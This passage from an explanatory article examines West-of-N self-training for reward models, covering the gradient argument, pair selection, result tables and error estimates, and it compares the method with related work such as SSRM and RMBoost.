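Light tails may not be enough, because the errors may also depend on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the scorer is right on average at every level of quality but makes noisy errors only on mediocre responses. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses, even though no error is heavy-tailed. The researchers think errors do depend on quality in practice, and they suspect this is why true quality fell under heavy optimization in OpenAI's overoptimization experiments. A systematic error,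 such as a preference for long answers, also departs from the model, because it recurs from prompt to prompt instead of averaging out.

### The check with GPT-4

Pace and colleagues measured label accuracy on the Reddit summaries by prompting GPT-4, with a few worked examples, to pick the better response in each pair. Agreement between GPT-4's picks and the labels rose as N increased to 64. At N = 64, it was higher than GPT-4's agreement with human labels on the comparisons where annotators had been most confident. The pairwise teacher's labels also scored higher on this measure than a pointwise teacher's.

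The researchers had considered that a large N might select for the teacher's errors and turn the trend downward, but they report seeing no such reward hacking in the range they tested. This is useful evidence because GPT-4 was not trained on the teacher's data and would not be expected to share all its mistakes. If errors peculiar to the teacher had increasingly determined the best and worst picks by N = 64, as in the 2% example, agreement should have started to fall. Rarer errors would have this effect only at a higher N, so the result doesn't show that the trend continues beyond 64.

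The comparison with human labels does not show that the teacher is a better judge than people are. The annotators had to compare whatever two summaries the data set contained, whereas the teacher could choose the two out of 64 that were easiest for it to tell apart.

Agreement with GPT-4 can also rise without the labels becoming more accurate. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, and it probably makes fewer when two summaries differ a lot, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's comparisons. Suppose the labels were 80% correct at every N, while GPT-4's accuracy rose from 70% to 95% as the pairs became more distinct. If their mistakes were independent, agreement would rise from 62% to 77%. Label accuracy is unlikely to stay constant if the real differences are growing, but this effect could explain part of the rise that Pace and colleagues measured.

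GPT-4's judgments also depend on the prompt. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) measured how well GPT-4 agreed with people on whether answers to factual questions were correct, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.518 with a prompt that contained no examples. Changes to the prompt raised its score to about the level of the older GPT-3.5, which had scored 0.726 with the study's standard prompt. Pace and colleagues' prompt for summaries contains five worked examples, with explanations that praise summaries for being concise and covering the main points. Different examples might have produced different agreement rates.

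The most important limitation is that GPT-4 cannot reveal mistakes that it shares with the teacher. Afrin and Shihab prove that no comparison of judges' scores can reveal shared mistakes without outside information. If two judges both give long summaries an undeserved extra point, their scores are exactly what they would be if long summaries really were one point better and neither judge had made a mistake. Adding more judges with the same bias doesn't help.

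Using a stronger judge as the standard does not solve this problem, because that judge's random errors look like an error shared by all the judges under test. Afrin and Shihab propose using two standards, ideally of different kinds, whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Summaries have no exact checker, so human ratings would be the obvious second standard, but Pace and colleagues used only GPT-4 for this check.

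## How can a reward model learn from labels it gave itself?

Accurate labels alone don't explain why self-training would improve a reward model. A student that starts as an exact copy of the teacher already agrees with every label the teacher assigns, including the wrong ones. The training loss shows that such labels can do little on their own, so any real gain must come from something else in the procedure.

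### What self-assigned labels do to the loss

Write g = r(A) − r(B) for the gap between two scores. The Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers A is then σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). If the label is a probability q, the loss on the pair is

loss = −q × log σ(g) − (1 − q) × log(1 − σ(g))

and its slope with respect to the gap is

σ(g) − q

Training therefore moves the gap until the model's probability equals q. When the same model supplied the label, q already equals σ(g), so the slope is zero and training on the pair doesn't change the model. If such pairs were mixed with human comparisons, they would pull the model back towards its old predictions whenever the human labels moved it. The soft labels in *Constitutional AI* avoided this problem because they came from a different model.

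Hard labels set q to 1 for whichever response the model already scores higher. If that is A, the slope becomes −(1 − σ(g)), which is negative at every gap, so training always widens the gap. The slope's size shrinks as the gap grows, from 0.43 for the earlier pair about Canberra (gap 0.3) to 0.03 for the pair about the wine stain (gap 3.4). Close pairs therefore affect the model most, even though their labels are the least reliable.

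If the teacher's probabilities match people's preferences, the whole push comes from the hard label overstating how often people prefer A. At a reward gap of 0.5, people would prefer A 62% of the time, but the hard label puts this at 100%, and the difference of 0.38 is the size of the push.

Training a model on its own hard labels may not change any of its predictions either, as Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) point out in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. The model already agrees with every label it assigned, so multiplying its scores by a large constant brings the loss close to zero without changing any prediction. A student that starts from different weights does get useful gradients at first, but its loss is still lowest when it reproduces the teacher's choices.

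Kumar and colleagues therefore consider it essential to regularize the model, which means limiting how large its weights can grow. When they removed regularization, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on a set of dated photographs and from 88% to 46% on gradually rotated handwritten digits. Human comparisons in the training mix have a similar effect on a reward model's scores. If the model scores the wrong response in a human-labelled pair 0.5 higher than the right one, multiplying all its scores by four raises the loss on that pair from 0.97 to 2.13.

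A student with limited freedom can also learn to use a feature that the teacher ignores. Suppose a teacher scores summaries only by whether they mention the poster's question, and those summaries also tend to get the facts right. Training the student to widen the score gap between the best and worst picks raises its weight on both features, because both help predict the labels. The student can then use factual accuracy to rank two summaries that the teacher would have scored equally. This improvement comes from the two features tending to occur together in the unlabelled responses. But if the summaries that mention the question also tend to be longer, the student will learn to prefer longer summaries in the same way.

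### Leaving out the doubtful pairs

Pace et al. tried ordinary self-training, with two random responses per prompt, on the Reddit summaries. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 70.2% on held-out human comparisons, and from 78.0% to 76.6% on those where annotators had been most confident. The best-of-N win rate barely moved (85.2% to 85.0%). These differences are small and have no error bars, but none of the three measures improved. He et al. likewise warn that training on all the pseudo-labels would leave a model's performance unchanged.

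Pace and colleagues attribute the noisy labels to near-ties. Accuracy rose above its starting level as N increased, reaching 72.5% with best-versus-worst pairs at N = 64. Dropping the least confident of those pairs further improved both accuracy and the best-of-N win rate. This fits the gradient argument, because near-ties have the least reliable labels and produce the largest gradients.

Pace and colleagues note that OpenAI got worse reward models in its early work on summarization after removing low-confidence human comparisons. They suggest that this was because filtering shrank an already limited data set, and because a human label on a close pair can still be informative. The person may have noticed something the model missed, whereas the model's own label on a close pair adds only a guess.

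### Averaging out random noise

A model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) study a simple case with two classes. They flip each label with probability p, train a linear classifier on the noisy labels, and then train again on the classifier's predictions for the same examples. In one simulation, the second round raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. When they moved the classes closer together but kept the noise and the number of examples the same, the second round did not improve accuracy.

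The first classifier averages over many examples, so random errors in the labels partly cancel out. It can then correctly label an example far from the decision boundary even if the label it received was wrong, and the second round trains on the corrected label. Near the boundary, its predictions are too unreliable to correct the labels.

Das and colleagues prove that retraining helps when p is close enough to one half and the number of examples n satisfies, up to constant factors,

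k × log k ≤ n ≤ d² / (1 − 2p)², where k = d / (1 − 2p)²

and d is the number of features. With fewer examples, the first classifier is presumably too poor to correct much. With more, it has probably averaged out most of the noise already.

Human comparisons are noisy enough for this effect to matter, and best-versus-worst selection supplies examples far from the boundary. Pairs of ordinary responses from one policy are more like the examples in the simulation where retraining failed. West-of-N doesn't match this setup exactly, because it labels new pairs and doesn't correct the errors in its human comparisons. The proof also assumes that label flips are independent of the example, so it doesn't cover systematic errors such as a preference for long summaries.

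For practical use, Das and colleagues recommend a stricter version that keeps only the examples where the prediction matches the given label. It added 6.4 percentage points on an image benchmark whose labels they had randomized for privacy, and it worked better than selecting by confidence. Because it needs a given label to compare against, it could filter the human-labelled half of West-of-N's training data but not the self-labelled half.

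### Learning from a better teacher

On the Reddit summaries, Pace and colleagues' pairwise teacher agrees with 72.5% of held-out human comparisons, while a pointwise model like the student, trained on the same human labels, agrees with 70.9%. Where the teacher and student disagree, σ(g) − q is no longer zero, so the student can learn from the teacher as it would from any more accurate labeller. This transfer between models is called distillation.

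The student's final accuracy on the summaries is also 72.5%, so distillation could account for the entire improvement on this test. Pace and colleagues report larger gains with a pairwise teacher than with a pointwise one, which suggests that distillation accounts for at least part of the improvement. But a better teacher isn't enough to improve the student. Training on random pairs made the student slightly worse, even though a pairwise model presumably labelled those pairs too, since the teachers were pairwise by default.

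### Training on the policy's own responses

Pace and colleagues found that the policy was orders of magnitude more likely to write the best-versus-worst responses than those in the human comparisons, even at N = 64. Dropping the pairs that the policy was least likely to write improved the student's best-of-N picks. It raised accuracy on the human comparisons less than the confidence filter did, which makes sense because those comparisons are off-policy.

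The random pairs were also on-policy, but training on them didn't improve the best-of-N win rate. So on-policy responses may help, but only when their labels are good enough.

To test self-training on unfamiliar data, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the gender of high-school seniors in portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years but only 75% on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised the 75% to 77%. Self-training on portraits from the years in between, in chronological order, raised it to 84% instead, because the changes at each step were small enough that most of the classifier's labels were still correct.

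A single round of West-of-N is closer to a direct jump, because the reward model goes straight from human comparisons of other models' responses to comparisons of the policy's own. How well this works should depend on how different the two sets of responses are. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee for each step requires the shift to be smaller than the margin between the classes, and even then it allows the loss to double.

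### Methods that keep fixed pairs

Two other methods use self-training without generating new responses. Semi-supervised reward modelling (SSRM), from He et al., starts with existing comparisons and hides most of their labels. The model labels the hidden part and keeps only the labels to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.8. It then trains on the human labels and the pseudo-labels it kept. Each round restarts from the original language model, because more than one pass over the data tends to cause overfitting.

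These are the average scores on the four main sections of RewardBench, in percent:

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human labels used | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Human labels only | 68.8 | 52.4 |
| After round 1 | 79.0 | 55.3 |
| After round 2 | 82.8 | 62.2 |
| After round 3 | 84.2 | 62.5 |
| All human labels | 86.2 | 65.8 |

Llama-3-8B gained 15 points, but it had a lot of room to improve. With a quarter of the human labels and no self-training, it scored 83.7. Three rounds of SSRM therefore helped about as much as quadrupling the human labels. He et al. chose the smaller starting share because starting with a quarter of the labels left little room to improve.

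Gemma-2B's progress flattened after the second round. Nearly all of the second round's gain came from the Reasoning section, where the model's score had fallen from 52% to 41% in the first round before rising to 68%. These swings make it hard to say how much any one round contributed. Still, the improved scorer produced better labels for training a policy, which scored 2.29 instead of 1.76 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

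The 0.8 threshold is useful only if the model's probabilities are realistic. After training on its human labels, Gemma-2B was underconfident: it was right more often than its probabilities implied. Hard labels widen the gaps between scores, which helps correct underconfidence, and Gemma-2B's probabilities were more realistic after three rounds. The same training could make an overconfident model's probabilities less realistic.

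One of He and colleagues' results is hard to explain by any of these routes. They ran SSRM on PairRM, an existing ranker with 0.4 billion parameters, without adding any human labels. PairRM's accuracy on the Safety section rose from 40% to 84% in one round. They suggest that its original training lacked safety data and that the unlabelled pairs filled the gap. But those pairs have no labels showing which response is safer, and a model that is wrong 60% of the time would probably mislabel many of them. PairRM may have learned useful features from other kinds of pairs.

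Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, start with 15% of the human labels and a pointwise model whose scores run from 0 to 1. In each round, the model scores the unlabelled pairs and applies the first rule that enough of them satisfy (600 on one data set):

1. Keep pairs in which one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45.
2. Keep pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3.
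3. If neither rule finds enough pairs, stop.

The researchers consider the second rule harder because it can select two good responses or two bad ones, but it also requires more confidence. The model computes its scores by applying σ to a raw reward. If those raw rewards are treated as Bradley-Terry scores, the first rule accepts pairs in which the preferred response has only a 0.60 probability of being better, while the second requires at least 0.77.

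The loss also weights pairs differently. It is max(0, Δ − gap), where Δ is a target margin. Every pair with a gap smaller than Δ gets the same push to widen the gap, and pairs with a larger gap get none.

Averaged over three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out comparisons was as follows:

| Data set | 15% of labels | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
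| Summaries | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Stack Overflow | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

The average gain is 7.88 points, and the final accuracy is 0.3 points below that of models trained on all the labels. The first round contributed 4.54 points on average. The second round, which added more of the same easy pairs, contributed the least and made one model worse. Accuracy rose again in the third round, after the switch to the second rule.

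Huang and colleagues also try to prove that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, provided the confident labels are right more than half the time. But the proof assumes its main point, that training on mostly correct labels improves the model. Their own second round is a counterexample, and so is Pace and colleagues' test with random pairs if most of those labels were right. Huang and colleagues write that a rigorous analysis is still needed.

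The first rule has another weakness, which Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) identify in *PerSPL*. A pairwise loss depends only on score differences, so a model can score one prompt's responses at 101 and 100 and another's at 1 and 0 and still order both pairs correctly. Comparing single responses with a fixed threshold then makes little sense. PerSPL, which learns the preferences of individual users, trains the two scores in each labelled pair to average zero. It also uses human labels to work out what a given score means, and it assigns no label in doubtful cases. West-of-N doesn't need comparable scores across prompts to choose its pairs, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

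The three methods for general reward models share some possible sources of gain and differ in others:

| Possible source of gain | West-of-N | SSRM | Self-Evolved Reward Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding doubtful pairs | Keeps the extremes of 64 responses | Drops labels below 0.8 | Uses score thresholds |
| Averaging out random noise | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| More accurate type of teacher | Pairwise teacher, pointwise student | No | No |
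| On-policy responses | Yes | No | No |

SSRM and Self-Evolved Reward Learning improved their reward models without a better type of teacher or on-policy responses, so a gain requires neither. But a method that uses fixed pairs is limited to those its model can already tell apart easily, which were about 8% of the unlabelled pairs in Llama-3-8B's first round. West-of-N can produce a widely separated pair for most prompts, but it needs 64 samples per prompt.

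The large gains also came from weak starting models, whereas West-of-N's teacher trained on half of a full data set. The closest comparison is a single test by Huang and colleagues, in which an 8-billion-parameter model started with 60% of the helpfulness labels. After self-training, it reached 71.8%, compared with 70.5% for the same model trained on all the human labels.

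## How much has the method improved reward models?

In Pace and colleagues' main experiment, one round of West-of-N raised a reward model's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, a larger gain than they got from doubling the amount of human data. Their results on two other data sets were less consistent, and another team's comparison showed no clear gain.

The experiments date from 2024, when Pace and colleagues presented them as a poster at a conference workshop. Both the policy and the reward models were versions of T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that is small and old by current standards. The researchers later added a test with a smaller model, Gemma 2B, on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. The teacher learned from only half the human comparisons.

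### Results on summaries

These are the results for the Reddit summaries, in percent. "Confident" means accuracy on the comparisons where annotators were most confident. The win rates come from the two raters described earlier, a small T5 model and GPT-4. Win rates after reinforcement learning (RL) are still measured against a response from the starting policy.

| Training data | Accuracy | Confident | Best-of-64, T5 | Best-of-64, GPT-4 | After RL, T5 | After RL, GPT-4 |
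|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human data | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| Half + RLAIF | 71.1 | 78.0 | 88.3 | 74.3 | 81.2 | 68.8 |
| Half + RLCD | 68.8 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 72.1 | 78.2 | 69.0 |
| All the human data | 71.6 | 78.4 | 89.7 | 73.7 | 83.2 | 70.6 |
| Half + West-of-N | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 85.1 | 70.9 |

West-of-N has the highest figure in every column, but its lead over the model trained on the full human data is at most 1.9 points. That model was a reasonable baseline, since its accuracy is slightly above the 71.3% that Zhao and colleagues had reported for the same kind of model.

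Pace and colleagues report an accuracy gain of up to about 2.2% from West-of-N, against about 1% from doubling the human data. The 2.2% looks like a relative increase, because West-of-N raised accuracy on this data set by 1.6 percentage points from 70.9%, which is a relative gain of between 2.2% and 2.3%. Adding the second half of the human data raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

This does not show that a label from the teacher is worth as much as a label from a person. The second half of the human data compares summaries that other models wrote, which Pace and colleagues say is probably why it helped less. A developer paying for new labels could instead ask people to compare the current policy's responses, as Meta did for Llama 2, but the experiment did not include that baseline. The West-of-N student also learned from a more accurate pairwise teacher, while the model trained on all the human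 data had no teacher.

The results after reinforcement learning matter most, because the purpose of a reward model is to train a policy. They are also a demanding test, because the researchers kept the version of each run's policy that its own reward model scored highest, so a reward model with exploitable errors would tend to do badly. West-of-N's advantage over the reward model trained on half the human data was 2.9 points according to the T5 rater and 1.7 according to GPT-4. Both advantages were smaller than those for best-of-64.

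The RLAIF and RLCD results show that a higher best-of-64 win rate doesn't guarantee a better policy. With the T5 rater as judge, adding RLAIF data raised the best-of-64 win rate by 3.1 points but lowered the win rate after reinforcement learning by 1.0. For RLCD, the changes were +1.6 and −4.0.

### Results on dialogue

The other data set, from Anthropic, contains about 170,000 comparisons between responses in a conversation. Roughly 70% concern helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and Pace and colleagues trained separate reward models for each.

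| Training data | Helpful: accuracy | Helpful: best-of-64, T5 | Helpful: best-of-64, GPT-4 | Harmless: accuracy | Harmless: best-of-64, T5 | Harmless: best-of-64, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human data | 65.5 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 |
| Half + RLAIF | 66.1 | 68.7 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| Half + RLCD | 65.6 | 70.0 | 77.1 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 73.3 |
| All the human data | 66.1 | 74.2 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 |
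| Half + West-of-N | 66.7 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

West-of-N again did better than training on half the human data in every column. Compared with training on all the human data, it did better on two measures, worse on three and equally well on one. Overall, its gains across the three tasks were therefore comparable to those from doubling the human data, and were larger only for summaries.

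### Weaker teachers

Pace and colleagues report that the gains are smaller when the starting model is less accurate, since a weaker teacher assigns more wrong labels. They tested this on the summaries by training teachers on three kinds of data. These are the gains from adding best-versus-worst pairs, in points:

| Teacher's training data | Starting accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Gain in best-of-64, T5 | Gain in best-of-64, GPT-4 |
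|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD only | 60.3% | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| RLAIF only | 68.6% | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Half the human data | 70.9% | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The accuracy results and the T5 rater's scores support the claim, but GPT-4's ratings showed nearly the same gain for the weakest teacher as for the strongest. With only three teachers, the pattern is suggestive at best.

It also seems to conflict with the results of He and colleagues, whose largest gain, 15 points, came from a model trained on one-sixteenth of the human labels. But the weakness may be different in each case. He and colleagues' model had too few labels, but they came from people, while the RLCD teacher's labels didn't match human preferences well. Self-training can make up for a shortage of labels more easily than for labels that are consistently wrong.

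The reward model in the RLAIF row was trained without human comparisons. After West-of-N, its accuracy was 69.9%, one point below that of the model trained on half the human data. Its best-of-64 win rates were at least as high as that model's, at 86.2% against 86.1% with the T5 rater and 74.8% against 72.8% with GPT-4.

### How independent are the raters?

The T5 rater is a version of T5-Large, a smaller model from the same family as the reward models. Pace and colleagues trained it on the test set of human comparisons, so its training data did not include the labels used to train the reward models.

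However, the same pool of annotators labelled both sets, and the responses in both came from the same sources, so the rater and the reward models could learn the same biases. The researchers also used the same test set to measure accuracy. Gains in accuracy and in the T5 rater's win rate are therefore not fully independent evidence.

The T5 rater is not especially accurate either. It agreed with 71.3% of human comparisons on summaries, 64.5% on helpfulness and 70.0% on harmlessness, slightly lower rates than those of the West-of-N students. Its ratings can still reveal an average difference over many prompts, as long as its mistakes don't favour one reward model over another.

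GPT-4 is the more independent rater, because another company trained it and Pace and colleagues only prompted it with examples. But the two raters often disagree about the size of an effect and sometimes about its direction. Adding RLAIF data for helpfulness lowered the best-of-64 win rate by 4.7 points according to the T5 rater and raised it by 3.0 according to GPT-4. Pace and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 may be biased towards models trained on AI feedback. They had used PaLM 2 to label the RLAIF data so that GPT-4 would not be rating models trained on its own labels. The evaluation relied on the two models and did not include human ratings of the final responses, which could have settled such disagreements.

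### How certain are the gains?

The tables contain no error bars or repeated runs. For the model trained on half the human data, the best-of-64 win rate measured by the T5 rater is 85.2% in one table and 86.1% in two others, although all the other figures for that model are the same. The gain from West-of-N on this measure is therefore either 5.2 or 4.3 points.

A rough calculation shows how much of each gain could be chance. The win rates average about 1,000 prompts. If each comparison is simply won or lost, and the comparisons for the two reward models are independent, the standard error of the difference between win rates p and q is

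√((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / 1,000)

This gives the following for West-of-N's gains over half the human data, with one standard error after each figure:

| | T5 rater | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-64 | 5.2 ± 1.5 | 2.2 ± 2.0 |
| Summaries, after RL | 2.9 ± 1.7 | 1.7 ± 2.0 |
| Helpfulness, best-of-64 | 0.4 ± 2.0 | 3.4 ± 1.8 |
| Harmlessness, best-of-64 | 3.2 ± 2.0 | 9.5 ± 1.9 |

Only two of the eight gains exceed twice their standard error. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because both reward models may have been tested on the same prompts and GPT-4's verdicts average two orderings of each pair. All eight gains are positive, which would be unlikely if the method had no effect, although they come from only three West-of-N students. There is fairly good evidence that West-of-N improves on half the human data, but only weak evidence that it beats all the human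 data, since its lead on summaries according to the T5 rater is 0.7 points with a standard error of 1.3.

Sampling error matters less for accuracy on the summaries, because that data set has tens of thousands of held-out comparisons. The missing information is how much accuracy varies when the same model is retrained from a different random start. One reward model took about a day to train and the whole set of experiments about two weeks, so repeating the main comparison a few times would have been practical.

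### Why did the win rate rise more than accuracy?

On the summaries, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, and the best-of-64 win rate, as judged by the T5 rater, rose by about 5 points. The earlier model with normal noise suggests that choosing among many responses only slightly magnifies a small improvement in the scorer, so this effect would explain little of the larger rise in win rate.

In that model, the highest-scored response has an average quality of ρ × m, where m is its score in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between score and quality. An ordinary response has an average quality of 0. The chance that the first beats the second is

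Φ(ρ × m / √(2 − ρ²))

averaged over the values that the highest of 64 scores can take. An accuracy of 70.9% on random pairs corresponds to a correlation of 0.61 and a win rate of about 86%. An accuracy of 72.5% corresponds to 0.65 and a win rate of about 88%. The predicted gain is just under 2 points, less than half of what the T5 rater measured.

Accuracy on the policy's own responses would have to rise from about 70% to 75% for the win rate to rise from 85.2% to 90.4%. The human comparisons might show only part of such an improvement, for several reasons.

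First, annotators make mistakes. If they mark the better summary 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, then measured accuracy equals 0.2 + 0.6 × true accuracy. A gain of 1.6 points on the test would therefore correspond to a true gain of about 2.7 points.

Pace and colleagues instead emphasize that an off-policy test can't fully measure what a reward model has learned about the policy's own responses. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because adding the second half of the human data, which was also off-policy, raised accuracy by only 0.7 points but the T5 rater's win rate by 4.5.

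The five-point gain may partly reflect the T5 rater's preferences, since the gain on the same task was 2.2 points when GPT-4 was the rater. The gain also shrinks by almost a point if 86.1% is the better estimate of the starting win rate.

### Tests by other teams

Few other teams seem to have tested West-of-N directly. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes it as a baseline for a method in which a language model writes one response and then deliberately writes a better or worse version of it. Most of the RMBoost team worked at Google, as did most of Pace's co-authors, but the two teams don't overlap.

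Shen and colleagues used a large model, PaLM 2-L, to generate the synthetic data. They then trained four small reward models on human comparisons alone and on a mixture of human comparisons and synthetic pairs. Their accuracy on held-out human comparisons was as follows, in percent:

| Reward model | UltraFeedback: human only | UltraFeedback: with West-of-N | Summaries: human only | Summaries: with West-of-N |
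|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-1 | 79.7 | 88.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini Nano-2 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| PaLM 2-XXS | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 86.3 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

Adding West-of-N pairs lowered the first three models' accuracy by 2 to 3 points on a third data set, which consists of long answers to questions. Accuracy fell in at least seven of the twelve combinations of model and data set. On the Reddit summaries, where Pace and colleagues had gained 1.6 points, accuracy hardly changed.

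These figures are much less precise than they look. Every accuracy in the main results for Gemini Nano-1 is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the researchers tested it on only 256 comparisons, although the test set for summaries has 83,629. Each figure would then have a standard error of almost 3 points, and the model's gain on summaries would be a single comparison (192 correct instead of 191). The only large change is the 8.6-point rise on UltraFeedback, where Nano-1's accuracy with human data alone was unusually low. RLCD and RMBoost raised that accuracy by at least as much.

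The ranking of the methods is more consistent. In the mixtures with human data, RLCD beat West-of-N in all twelve combinations, whereas Pace and colleagues found the opposite ranking on summaries. One possible reason is that PaLM 2-L is good at following RLCD's contrasting instructions. For the question-answering data, those instructions also included a human-written reference answer, which West-of-N may not have had.

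RMBoost is not a close replication of West-of-N. Its list of baselines describes the method only as choosing the best and worst candidates from a pool, without giving N or the scorer. The starting models had already been trained on all the human comparisons instead of half. Pace and colleagues would also expect the method to help least with accuracy on human comparisons. Shen and colleagues did compare best-of-9 picks, but only against those of their own method, so their results don't show whether West-of-N pairs improved the picks.

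Unlike Pace and colleagues, they tested training on best-versus-worst pairs alone. On summaries, this gave accuracies 4 to 9 points lower than training on human comparisons alone.

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) tested a related kind of self-labelling. They started with 1,000 human comparisons, generated new responses with Llama-3.1-8B, and had either the reward model itself or a separate, well-trained reward model rank them. Each resulting model then picked the best of 16 responses, and a third reward model scored the picks. The scores below have no fixed scale, so only the differences matter.

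| Labels for the added pairs | Dialogue: start | Dialogue: 8× data | Summaries: start | Summaries: 8× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model itself | 1.49 | 1.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| A separate, well-trained reward model | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |

Training the reward model on its own labels produced about a third of the gain that better labels produced on dialogue, and a ninth on summaries. With twice the data, self-labelling slightly lowered the dialogue score, to 1.42. This experiment did not use best-versus-worst selection, and its teacher, trained on 1,000 comparisons, was much weaker than Pace and colleagues' teacher, trained on 32,000. The result supports their view that a weak teacher limits what self-training can achieve.

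Best-versus-worst pairs also appear in work where the reward model doesn't assign the labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collect responses from 30 language models. In one baseline, a separate judge rates all 30 responses to each prompt, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated become a training pair. Their own methods use the reward model to find two responses likely to differ greatly in quality, then ask the judge which is better. They report that these methods outperform earlier ways of choosing pairs, and match or beat them with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. This is evidence that a reward model can usefully select widely separated pairs for its own training, but it doesn't show that the reward model can do without a judge, because the judge still supplies the labels.

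## Which pair should be kept, and how large should N be?

Of all the pairs among N responses, the best-versus-worst pair is the most likely to be labeled correctly, but it is also usually the easiest comparison. In the wine-stain example, training on this pair teaches a reward model to prefer soaking the shirt to ironing it. To choose between the top two answers, the model would have to give a higher score for the advice about tumble-drying, and the pair provides little evidence about that.

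In the earlier model with normal noise, when score and quality have a correlation of 0.6, the best- and worst-scored of 64 responses differ in quality by 2.8 standard deviations on average, while the two highest-quality responses differ by only about 0.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that obviously bad rejected responses may teach a reward model about refusals or format but not about subtle truthfulness, while pairs that are too similar can make labels noisy and expensive.

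Experiments have found benefits from both wide and narrow gaps. Much of the apparent conflict comes from a difference in who supplies the labels.

### Wide gaps and the scorer's own labels

When the teacher labels its own pairs, the evidence favours keeping the best and worst responses. Pace and colleagues found that accuracy on the Reddit summaries fell slightly at N = 2, then rose as N increased to 64, the largest value they tried. Since the method keeps one pair per prompt, N = 64 takes 32 times as many samples as N = 2 to produce the same number of pairs.

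They also tried keeping the best response but pairing it with a random one from the same sample. These are the results, in percent, with the T5 model as rater:

| Pairs added to half the human data | Accuracy | Confident | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| Two random responses | 70.2 | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| Best and a random response | 69.5 | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| Best and worst | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 |

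Rejecting the worst response instead of a random one raised accuracy by 3.0 points and the win rate by 3.4, with a standard error of about 1.4 on the win rate. Mislabelled pairs, the explanation Pace and colleagues give, can't account for the whole difference. In the model with normal noise, labels are right about 70% of the time for two random responses, 87% for best-versus-random pairs and 99% for best-versus-worst pairs. If only label accuracy mattered, the student trained on best-versus-random pairs would rank in the middle, but it had the lowest accuracy of all.

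Best-versus-random pairs may teach a narrower skill, telling a top response from an ordinary one. The best-of-64 test also measures this skill, whereas the human comparisons mostly involve two ordinary responses. This could explain why the student got better at the best-of-64 test and worse at the human comparisons. But its 1.8-point gain in win rate is close to the standard error of 1.5, so the gain may be due to chance.

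The confidence filter drops prompts on which even the best-versus-worst gap is small, so its gains also suggest that wide gaps help. The likelihood filter's gains are the only sign in these experiments that a pair can be too unusual to be useful.

### Narrow gaps and outside labels

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, take the opposite approach. They start with pairs that people or other models have already labelled. They score both responses using the implicit reward from a language model already trained with DPO, then subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap, reasoning that close pairs produce the largest gradients.

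They then trained a reward model with 2 billion parameters on the selected pairs. These are its scores on RewardBench, in percent. People labelled the first data set, and the other three are synthetic.

| Data set | Overall: smallest gaps | Overall: random 10% | Overall: all pairs | Chat Hard: smallest gaps | Chat Hard: random 10% | Chat Hard: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 60.4 |
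| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Pairs with small gaps beat a random tenth of the data every time, but the full data set had a higher overall score than those pairs in three of the four cases. Qi and colleagues report that their selection beats the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but in their detailed scores for reward models, it does so in 11 of 20.

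The improvement on Chat Hard, the section with trick questions, fits the idea that close pairs teach finer distinctions. But Reasoning scores were lower than with the full data on all four data sets, and on Skywork they were 22 points lower (61.4% against 83.5%). The scores have no error bars.

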